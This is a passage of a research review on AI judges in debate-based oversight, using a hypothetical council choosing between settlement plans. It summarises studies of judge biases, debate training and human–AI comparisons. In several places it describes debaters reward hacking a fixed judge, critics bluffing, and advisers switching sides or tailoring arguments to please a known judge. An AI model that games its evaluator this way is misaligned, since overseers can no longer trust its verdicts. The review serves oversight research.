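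UK AISI has met the same difficulty in its work on debate. Its post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that a judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. A reader asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answers. The reply gave two partial solutions. Sometimes people can get more accurate answers with more resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and time, and compare the judge's answers with those. Otherwise, developers could raise the amount of error the system tolerates until it stops being useful, then lower it slightly.

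Neither method helps the council much. Training and reflection did not protect the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested from order effects, so a larger team of experts might make the same errors despite taking more care. The other method finds out how cautious a developer can be, which may not be cautious enough given the judge's errors. A speaker on Forethought's podcast was also sceptical that recursive self-evaluation, in which AI systems assess their own assessments, would work well enough.

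The council can still test an AI judge for consistency, as psychologists test people, by swapping the order of the advisers or the names of the plans. But a judge that passes may still be a bad one. For example, a judge that always gives the number of lives a weight of 0.5 would pass every test of this kind. In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the trained model changed its answer to an ambiguous dilemma 6.6% of the time when the options were reordered, down from 14.3% before training. But when people described their own conflicts, it sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often.

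None of this makes AI judges worse than people, since nobody can check the council's values against known right answers either. Every check eventually relies on a judgment that no one has verified, but the council can choose whose judgment that is. Its members may reasonably prefer to rely on the people who will live with the result.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

One way to keep an AI judge's decisions based on human judgment is to train it on people's verdicts, as *AI safety via debate* proposed. Developers can check how closely its verdicts match people's by showing the same debate to the judge and to people.

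A judge model inherits the prejudices that its human judges share, and it can exaggerate them. Suppose 60% of people would say that the adviser for plan A won. A model that always predicts the likelier verdict will pick that adviser every time, so 100 councils that would have split about 60 to 40 with human judges will all choose A. The model could report the 60% instead, which would reflect the human judges more accurately, but a council that wanted a verdict would still have to decide what to do with the number.

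On unfamiliar questions, the model's judgments may depart from people's altogether. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) lists studies of language models that found amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions, differences between the models' values and people's, and only weak agreement with human moral judgments once researchers looked beyond correlation. The last finding matters for verdicts because a model could rank a hundred population plans in the same order as people and still draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable somewhere else, giving the opposite verdict on every plan between its line and theirs. A model trained to predict verdicts should do better than this on familiar cases, but its training is little evidence of how it will do on cases unlike any that people have judged.

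Debaters gain by finding arguments that the judge model and people would judge differently. Suppose a judge model agrees with people on 98% of ordinary debates. Debaters that have learned which arguments cause the other 2% of verdicts to differ might use them in half their debates, while a test on ordinary debates would still show 98% agreement. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a similar danger for human judges, in which trained debaters concentrate on strange questions that people rarely encounter and often get wrong.

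Developers can respond by showing people the debates that trained advisers produce, and retraining the judge model wherever its verdicts differ from theirs. This should work where people have stable opinions. But a debate about centuries of settlement may raise considerations that nobody has thought about, and people's first answers may be confused. The model would then learn verdicts that the same people might take back a week later. So matching people's verdicts is not enough to provide the "good human input" that Buhl and colleagues require. That input must reliably reward correct answers, even when the judges are simulated.

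The Forethought podcast also raised the possibility that selecting against moral conclusions people find weird could lock in something mediocre. A judge model that closely matches people does this selecting. If people would have rejected a strange but correct argument, the argument loses, and the advisers learn not to make it.

The UK AISI post proposes a safeguard against judges' errors. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, may overrule the judge on up to a fraction ε of questions. In theory, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions that small. A factual argument with many independent supports might survive, but the case for plan A probably would not, because so much of it depends on how much the number of lives counts, and Bob could overrule the judge on that question alone. If Alice were defending plan B, Bob could overrule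 the same answer in the other direction, so the safeguard would protect the council from a bad verdict mainly by leaving it with no verdict.

### What an audit can find

Defenders of AI judges can reply that one fixed judge is easier to audit than many debaters. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring: discrimination may be easier to detect and remove if every outcome depends directly on a single algorithm's ranking. An auditor could give the council's AI judge thousands of versions of the same debate, changing the number of lives slightly each time, to find where its verdict changes. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that happens when A's score for number drops to 2.6. An auditor couldn't learn as much about a human judge, because no council member would sit through that many debates.

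This is a real advantage, because an audit could reveal that a judge strongly favours large populations or that last month's update changed its leaning, and councils could then refuse to use it. But no audit can show that 0.5 is too much. In the digit experiment, it was possible to see when the liar had won because the true digits were known. In a moral debate, the liar's win would look like a good argument for plan A.

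The audit also holds only while the judge stays the same. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one model as both judge and debater, so the two changed together. In a separate test, the judge failed to settle on a winner in 34% of argument pairs before training and 47% afterwards. Freezing the judge avoids this but gives the debaters a fixed target. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which gaming a test is most rewarding when there is only one test, though they add that gaming one test out of many can also be rewarding.

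### Does judging take less ability than debating?

*AI safety via debate* assumes that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so a judge model can be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. An amateur Go player who could never have found a professional's moves can still count the score at the end. In the paper's example from abstract mathematics, both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what these terms mean can still see that the free functor must be unique too.

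If the assumption is right, the council could reduce the risk of steering by choosing a small judge from a different developer than its advisers and running it on the council's own computers. No company could then change the judge without the council's knowledge.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They gave their small judge and a much larger one 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. When a judge picked the same winner in both orders, the small judge agreed with people 78.5% of the time and the large one 80.4%. On the closest pairs, both did little better than chance, at 55% and 57%. However, the small judge reached no consistent decision on a third of the pairs, compared with about a tenth for the large one.

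These were single arguments rather than debates, and the test was whether the judges liked the same ones people did. Carro and colleagues found that weaker AI models, unlike people, do not correct their judgments through debate, which is a reason to doubt small judges. But even a more capable judge would lack the missing weights. Counting the score settles a game of Go because the rules define what counts, whereas a judge of a moral debate could follow every step of the advisers' arguments and still not know how many extra lives make up for a given loss of quality.

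### Publishing the standards

The council could instead set the weights itself and publish them. Giovannelli and Kent's system allows this, since the user chooses a system of logic, an ethical theory, how much each counts and how big a lead one side needs to win an exchange. If the council fixes its weights at 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35 before the debate, the company behind the judge no longer chooses them, and future settlers can see them and object. The council can also run the judge again with other weights to see how much the result depends on them. Of the three replies, this one does the most to answer the argument about steering, because it takes away the judge's control over the weights.

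The judge still controls the scores. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a judge could give B the verdict by scoring A's advantage in number at 2.5 instead of 4, without changing the published weights. Giovannelli and Kent also caution that setting a weight to zero doesn't fully remove a consideration's influence, because language models absorb implicit values in training. Even the required lead can favour one side. If the council's judge required a lead of 0.6, the weights that favour B would produce no winner, because B leads by only 0.55, while A would still win under the weights that favour A.

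It also matters who writes the standards. If the company does, its influence is at least in the open. If the council does, it has to decide how much the number of lives should count, which is much of what it wanted the debate to help with. A standard could avoid the issue by covering only how the advisers argue, for example by penalising an adviser that ignores an objection, but then the judge again chooses the weights. Published weights seem most useful to a council that already agrees on its priorities and needs help applying them to a complicated plan, since members who disagree would have to settle their priorities among themselves before the judge could begin.

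## What do experiments show about how AI judges decide?

An AI judge's weights can steer the council only if they are strong enough to change verdicts, which experiments can test. In the experiment closest to the council's situation, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had AI systems debate moral questions in front of an AI judge (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*).

### AI debates about moral questions

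The researchers collected 250 moral scenarios and 50 matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's own view. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145 of the 300. The models debated these in every pairing, with each debater taking three turns of about 200 words, and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's argument until the round was over. In sequential debates, the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before replying.

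Many published examples are easy, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam or whether a judge should take a bribe. Models give stable answers to such questions because one answer is much easier to defend, so the results are a weaker guide to a real dilemma like the choice between plans A and B.

In the simultaneous debates, each model defended both answers to every question, so no model could win by being assigned the better side. o3 still won 80% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. If the council assigns plan A to the stronger of two advisers, it gives that plan an unfair advantage.

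But the answer itself also mattered. When the judge heard the same question debated repeatedly, it chose the same answer 84.5% of the time in simultaneous debates, 85.9% in sequential debates and 77.7% in consultancies, where the lowest possible figure is 50%. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. But the questions were easy, so the judge may have just recognised the better answer. The researchers did not measure the judge's views beforehand, so the figures are consistent with either explanation.

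All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for views they already held. The researchers rated persuasiveness on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In the sequential debates, o3 was 101.6 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. When both argued for their own views, their ratings were almost identical. Claude Sonnet 4 fell behind because it did much worse when defending answers it rejected.

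Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters on most questions, so a debater arguing for its own view was usually arguing for the judge's view too. On either explanation, if both of the council's advisers privately prefer plan B, the one defending plan A starts at a disadvantage. The council can ask each adviser beforehand which plan it prefers. It can also have them swap plans and debate again, which cancels out differences between the advisers but not the effect of a preference they share.

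In a separate test, another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for its own view and one against. It rated the arguments against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It also rated them as slightly more aggressive, picking them as the less attacking of the pair 46.4% of the time. So the arguments that scored better on quality were on the side that tended to lose. This may be partly because GPT-5-chat was a different judge and read single arguments rather than whole debates. Still, a council that tried to avoid setting moral weights by scoring only how well the advisers argue, for example on clarity and evidence, could favour the plan that the advisers themselves think is worse.

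Before each sequential debate and consultancy, the researchers described the judge to a debater and let the debater choose which answer to defend. They wrote the descriptions to conflict with the debater's own view. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, was told that the judge was vindictive. Debaters frequently switched to the answer that such a judge would like, but rarely switched when they had no description (p < 0.0001). The descriptions were fictional, since the researchers had told the real judge to be objective. The council can prevent switching by assigning each adviser a plan, but an adviser that knows the judge's outlook can still tailor its arguments, which is a reason to tell the advisers as little as possible about the judge.

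The study used no human judges, and its only AI judge was a small model that is now old. A stronger judge might be easier or harder to persuade.

### Verdicts that depend on order

In five of the six pairings of models, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the sequential debates. Each pair held 290 of these debates, so if speaking order didn't affect the judge, the second speaker would win about 145, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. A significant advantage therefore takes at least about 162 wins, or 56%.

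Carro and colleagues describe the second speaker's advantage as a bias in the judge. But the second speaker may have presented a better case, because it could answer everything its opponent said and nobody could answer its last turn. The first speaker had also chosen an answer to suit the fictional judge, often against its own view, and the second speaker got whichever answer was left. The real judge tended to pick the same answer whoever defended it, so some of the second speaker's advantage may have come from having the easier side. If the advisers made their statements simultaneously, the council would avoid most of these problems.

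Order can matter even when the arguments stay exactly the same. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families compare pairs of answers to everyday requests, once in each order. In 55.4% of cases, the judge named a different winner when the order changed. Random wavering can't explain a figure that high. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, it will contradict itself with probability

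2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 0.5. The judges were in fact following position, choosing the answer displayed first 77.8% of the time. Google's Gemma 2 was the worst, reversing itself on 78.8% of pairs. A council could show its judge both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but with a judge like Gemma 2 it would get a verdict only about a fifth of the time. These were fairly small models from 2024, so a current judge may well do better, and the same test would show whether it does.

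AI judges can also influence one another. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, choosing those that had divided users most. Pairs of models discussed each case until they agreed or had completed four rounds, with no separate judge. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of the discussions ended in agreement after one round. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only 40% did. When the two models answered at the same time and then compared verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed its mind in only 3.1% of cases, so it was not generally open to persuasion. If the council consults several AI judges, it should therefore collect their verdicts separately, because a unanimous verdict may otherwise reflect only the order in which they spoke.

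### Training debaters against an AI judge

Systems trained on an AI judge's verdicts learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on an AI judge's verdicts, and reward hacking is winning those verdicts without doing the task well.) They used mathematics problems so that they could check the results against an answer key, which they kept out of the training. They trained one model to play both a solver and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, which they left unchanged, judged each solution by voting on it eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

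Without a critic, the solver won more and more votes while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the answer key for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. That peak was 74.7%, only slightly higher than the 72.6% reached without a critic. The solver reached 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the answer key. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

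The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This judge was much easier to exploit, even with a critic. When the solver could also reply to the critique, accuracy recovered almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with a critique alone. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge. So if the council runs a small judge on its own computers, letting each adviser answer the other's objections could make up for some of the judge's weakness.

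Debate did not make the debaters honest. Critics facing the weak judge often bluffed, and solvers escalated in their replies. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction. The researchers also had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, because without a cap the critic ended up winning almost every debate. They think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them, but acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

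The critic also had to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary runs, a critic that stayed fixed was no better than none. In a further test, the critic easily learned to recognise wrong solutions when that was its task, but made slow progress when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. An adviser may therefore know where the other's argument fails and still be unable to convince the judge.

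This is the best evidence so far that an opponent can protect a fixed AI judge during training, but it comes from a subject in which an objection is either valid or not. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective truth to rely on.

### Judges that resemble the debaters

Several experiments have found that AI judges favour models like themselves. Awuni and colleagues compared how much support each model family's answers received from a judge of the same family and from the other judges. Every family did better with its own judge, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading. About half of the strong apparent bias of Alibaba's Qwen judge on that measure arose because Qwen's answers were good and the other judges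 liked them too.

Familiarity may be part of the cause. The judges could more easily predict text from their own model family, and the preference shrank by 61% once the researchers controlled for this, although that doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference. Familiarity would also explain why making answers anonymous doesn't solve the problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding which model had written an answer removed only about 8% of judges' bias towards their own answers.

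Not every judge shows the bias. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of three families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found a relatively strong bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro and a weak one in GPT-4o. The council would have to test the judge it planned to use.

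This favouritism matters most when the advisers come from different developers and the judge comes from one of those developers. If all three belong to one family, favouritism gives neither adviser an advantage, but the judge may miss whatever both advisers miss. For example, if neither adviser mentions the animals that already live in the territory, a judge with the same blind spot won't notice the omission, and the transcript will look complete.

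*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern on knowledge questions. The researchers measured how much more often two models made the same mistakes than their accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right only 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

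Choosing a judge from another developer should therefore help, but perhaps less as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

### Measured moral leanings

Models also often reach different verdicts on the same moral question. In the Reddit cases, before any discussion, GPT-4.1 decided that the person telling the story was not at fault about 80% of the time, compared with about 55% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had another model identify the values behind each verdict. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, while the other two emphasized empathy and dialogue more.

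A model's answers to direct questions may not show how it will judge a debate. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas. When asked directly, the models often answered that the matter was debatable. When the same models compared two opposing answers, they usually chose one, although they could declare a tie. In moral dilemmas, they often chose whatever saved more lives. This tendency might make a judge favour plan A, even though creating more people is very different from saving people who already exist. The council could test whether its judge treats the two alike.

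Radharapu and colleagues also conclude that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. They base this on a judge's rate of ties, which hardly changed when they replaced the debaters. But a judge could declare the same number of ties and still change which side it favoured, so the repeated verdicts in Carro and colleagues' experiment are better evidence for a fixed stance.

Easy cases are a poor test of these leanings. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models deciding who should receive a donated organ can appear to agree with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones. All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may lean differently.

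A judge's leanings may not be consistent either. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a test in which he and two colleagues wrote series of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last. They repeatedly asked models to choose between these and unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose the better outcomes more often, but the best models scored only 70% to 80% on this measure. Lazar cautions that such forced choices are not meant to predict how models act in practice. Still, the results complicate auditing a judge by raising the number of lives in plan A until the verdict changes, because an incoherent judge might switch from B to A and then back to B as the number kept rising.

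### Assessing the reasoning as well as the verdict

If no answer key exists, the council could look at how a judge reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that researchers should do the same. They surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict.

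The paper objects to reference answers because reasonable people disagree about most moral questions of any complexity. We expect other people to be reasonable even if they don't share all our moral views, and the paper proposes the same standard for AI. A reasonable system reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. People can then predict how it will respond to reasons and cooperate with it even when they disagree with it.

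This approach would let the council reject a bad judge without first agreeing on the right plan. Supporters of A and of B could both see that a judge had ignored a relevant fact or contradicted itself. But two judges could pass every test and still give opposite verdicts, and the standard offers no way to choose between them.

Current models do well on parts of this standard. Lazar reports that irrelevant details barely affected how well they picked out what mattered morally in a written case. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, he and his co-authors had models write marking schemes for answers to moral dilemmas, and these scored as high as 89% when compared with philosophers' schemes. Lazar concludes that models can already reason well about single written cases or soon will. These results count against dismissing AI judges as morally incompetent. But a good marking scheme for the council's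 debate would list the number of lives, their quality and reversibility without settling how much each should count.

Written cases also make the task easier. Snoswell and colleagues complain that nearly all tests use short scenarios in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. This is less of a problem for a debate judge, since the advisers do much the same thing. But the judge would also have to notice what both advisers had left out, and scenarios that contain only the relevant facts can't test that.

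Even when a judge gives good reasons, it may not be following them. Lazar notes that current models can easily justify any side of a problem, so he puts great weight on coherence across cases. The council can test for coherence with a new case. If the judge says it chose plan B because it refuses to trade quality of life for numbers, the council can give it a case in which the same principle supports a plan it would otherwise reject. If the judge then abandons the principle, it probably had some other reason for choosing B.

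## How do human and AI judges compare on the same questions?

Most experiments on AI judges don't include human judges, so the council can't learn from them whether to trust a model's judgment over its own. A few studies have given people and models the same questions. Almost all of these questions had an answer key, which makes a comparison possible but is also a reason for caution in applying the results to plans A and B.

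### Who improved and who was right

For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. One claim in each pair was true. In one pair, the first claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded research into them and then gave up. Each pair was linked to a more general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and people who get the general question wrong tend to get the specific one wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. Neither debater had any text that the judge couldn't read.

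The researchers analysed 507 decisions by people recruited online and more than 75,000 by AI models. Each person chose between the two claims, went through a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. Of the 92 people who read a debate about the claims they were judging, 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen switched to the true claim and four switched away from it. Among the 80 people in consultancies, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

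This is good evidence that debate helped, but people were still not very accurate. Someone who guessed 92 times by tossing a coin would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The debate group also began ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Chance could easily produce the gap between their final scores.

The AI judges began much higher than the people. The table shows the results for the people and six of the models in Carro and colleagues' experiment. The last column gives the change in the number of wrong answers.

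| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | +43% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's improvement (p = 0.044) and the sharp decline of Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was just short of significance (p = 0.068).

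In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people gained more percentage points of accuracy from debate than the models did, but every commercial model was right more often than people, both before and after debate. "Weaker" in the title means weaker than the debaters, and most of the models were far stronger than the people on these questions. The comparison of gains also depends on the measure, since GPT-5.2 eliminated a larger share of its errors than people did. A council that wanted a correct answer about supersonic aircraft should have asked one of the larger models, and with some of them it should have done so without a debate.

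### What the balanced sample does to the comparison

The researchers arranged for about half of the people to begin with a false general belief. This let them see how often debate corrected a mistake and how often it talked someone out of a correct view. It also affects the headline figures. People who began with the true general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%, and people who began with the false one went from 20.0% to 44.4%. If g is the share of people who start with the true belief, the expected accuracy is

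before the debate: 0.617g + 0.200(1 − g)

after the debate: 0.702g + 0.444(1 − g).

With g = 0.5, accuracy rises from about 41% to 57%. In a better-informed group, with g = 0.9, it rises from 58% to 68%, and in a badly misinformed one, with g = 0.1, from 24% to 47%. These figures are rough, because each group had fewer than 50 people and neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself. But the 16-point gain depends on this particular mix of people and topics. The mix was even mainly because the researchers chose topics that few people know much about. They also discarded some answers at random to balance the groups, but the groups were already fairly even.

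People would rank below the commercial models however many people had begun with the true belief. Even if everyone had, people would have reached about 70%, compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 79%.

The AI judges also had a different kind of advantage, because their training data probably included the relevant facts. Carro and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by instructing a model to hold the true general belief in half of its judgments and the false one in the other half. The model could abandon the assigned belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The five commercial models then scored between 51% and 61%, close to the human figure.

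However, they did not respond to debate as people had. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. In a variant where the final question concerned a different claim on the same topic, its accuracy rose from 89% to 96% with the true belief and fell from 15% to 6% with the false one. The debate had pushed the model further towards the belief it was instructed to hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% with the false belief. The researchers acknowledge that a model may find it hard to reconcile an instruction to hold a belief with an instruction to revise it, so these results may reflect instruction-following more than stubbornness. Either way, the council faces the risk that hearing both advisers will strengthen any outlook on population that a company's instructions give an AI judge.

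### Voting and talking

The council has several members, so Carro and colleagues' results for groups are also relevant. They formed the groups afterwards, sorting 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted the votes. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the figures were 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%). Debate added 14 correct groups under either rule (p = 0.028), and weighting added two both before and after the debate.

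Many of these voters came from experiments in which people discussed the question in a chat room after the debate. When people talked to one another, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed it with two AI models, each arguing for one of the claims, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. A council that votes immediately after the debate may lose little accuracy by skipping the discussion, at least on questions of this type.

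Groups of AI judges gained less. Majority voting raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8% with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and seven copies did no better. In the panels of three, either two copies held the true belief and one the false belief, or the reverse. Jury theory would predict little gain from adding voters who share one another's mistakes. Making the copies reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When three copies discussed the question without having to agree, a judge in the minority gave up the right answer 26% of the time and the wrong one 18% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The instructions also gave these judges different demographic profiles, so the benefit may not have come from the mixture of models.

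### Claims that people care about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an experiment on COVID-19, a subject many people feel strongly about. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Both groups judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, while two copies of GPT-4o argued and cited sources.

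Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Both camps gained about seven points, so debate helped even participants with strong prior beliefs. In consultancies, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Practice and selection may explain part of debate's advantage, because the debates came later and the researchers kept only 51 of the 68 participants for them, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. However, starting accuracy was similar in both formats.

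Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, but only slightly. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.272 before a debate, slightly worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 after it, slightly better. After a consultancy, they scored 0.335.

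AI judges without any special instructions did about as well as people, who were right 70% of the time after the same kind of debate. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, 70.7%. The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas that copied the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. Its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and could tailor their arguments to it. This improvement is odd because the people GPT-4o was imitating were less accurate, and the study does not establish what caused it.

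Nor did the personas reproduce the people. With a persona, the model gave the same verdict as the human judge in 66.1% of debates, compared with 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on

0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.22 = 0.61

of true-or-false claims. Agreement with the personas was only about five points higher than that, and the imitation had done nothing to raise it. If the council replaced its members with AI copies that had their ages, politics and opinions, it might get better verdicts on some factual claims, but they would not reliably be the members' verdicts.

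The researchers also ran debates on 184 claims about climate change, with AI judges only. The results suggest that the advantage of debate over a wrong consultant extends beyond COVID-19, but they don't show how AI judges compare with people.

### When debate helps an AI judge

Models often know the answer already, so a fairer test of debate compares it with asking the judge directly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this on nine sets of questions, using judges mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It also beat direct answers when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but it had little or no advantage over them when nothing was hidden, as in mathematics or general knowledge. The researchers suspected that models had been trained to answer questions but rarely to judge an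 argument between two others.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps even though nothing is hidden from the judge. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the solver also defended its answer unopposed, a setup called consultancy. In three of five pairings of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two it made no difference.

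In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and once a critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairings were also the stronger ones, so general ability may explain their success. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening objection, and rebuttals made no measurable difference.

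A judge can check an objection to a computer program by working through an input on which the program fails. If the adviser for plan B objects that plan A's farms can't feed its population, the judge can check the arithmetic. If the adviser objects that plan A gives too much importance to numbers, the judge has no similar check and may be able to do little more than summarise what it has heard. The other condition is equally hard to apply, because without an answer key no one can tell whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising the right plan.

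### Error and discretion in a legal case

Law lies somewhere between facts and morals, because judges have to get the rules right but also weigh considerations that the rules leave open. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave several AI models a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. In the case, a woman is severely injured while a friend is driving. Her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life come to $750,000, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

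Thirteen of the human judges received a version set in a Wyoming court, where a fixed rule requires applying the law of the state where the accident happened. The other 48 received a version set in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied which state that was and which friend seemed more sympathetic.

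The human judges followed the law, as the experiment defined it, 52% of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 90%. Neither the people nor the models significantly favoured the sympathetic party. Posner and Saran had previously tested GPT-4o on a war-crimes appeal. It followed precedent much as law students had, while professional judges were more inclined to favour a sympathetic defendant.

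The 52% figure, though close to chance, combines two very different results. Under Wyoming's rule, 10 of 13 judges followed the law. Under South Dakota's standard, only 22 of 48 did, but what counts as following the law there is debatable. Posner and Saran point out that the standard lists several connections to consider and that the materials include grounds for not applying the law of the state of shared residence. Human judges also applied the cap less often than the experiment's definition required, in 31% of cases instead of 46%. They may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation.

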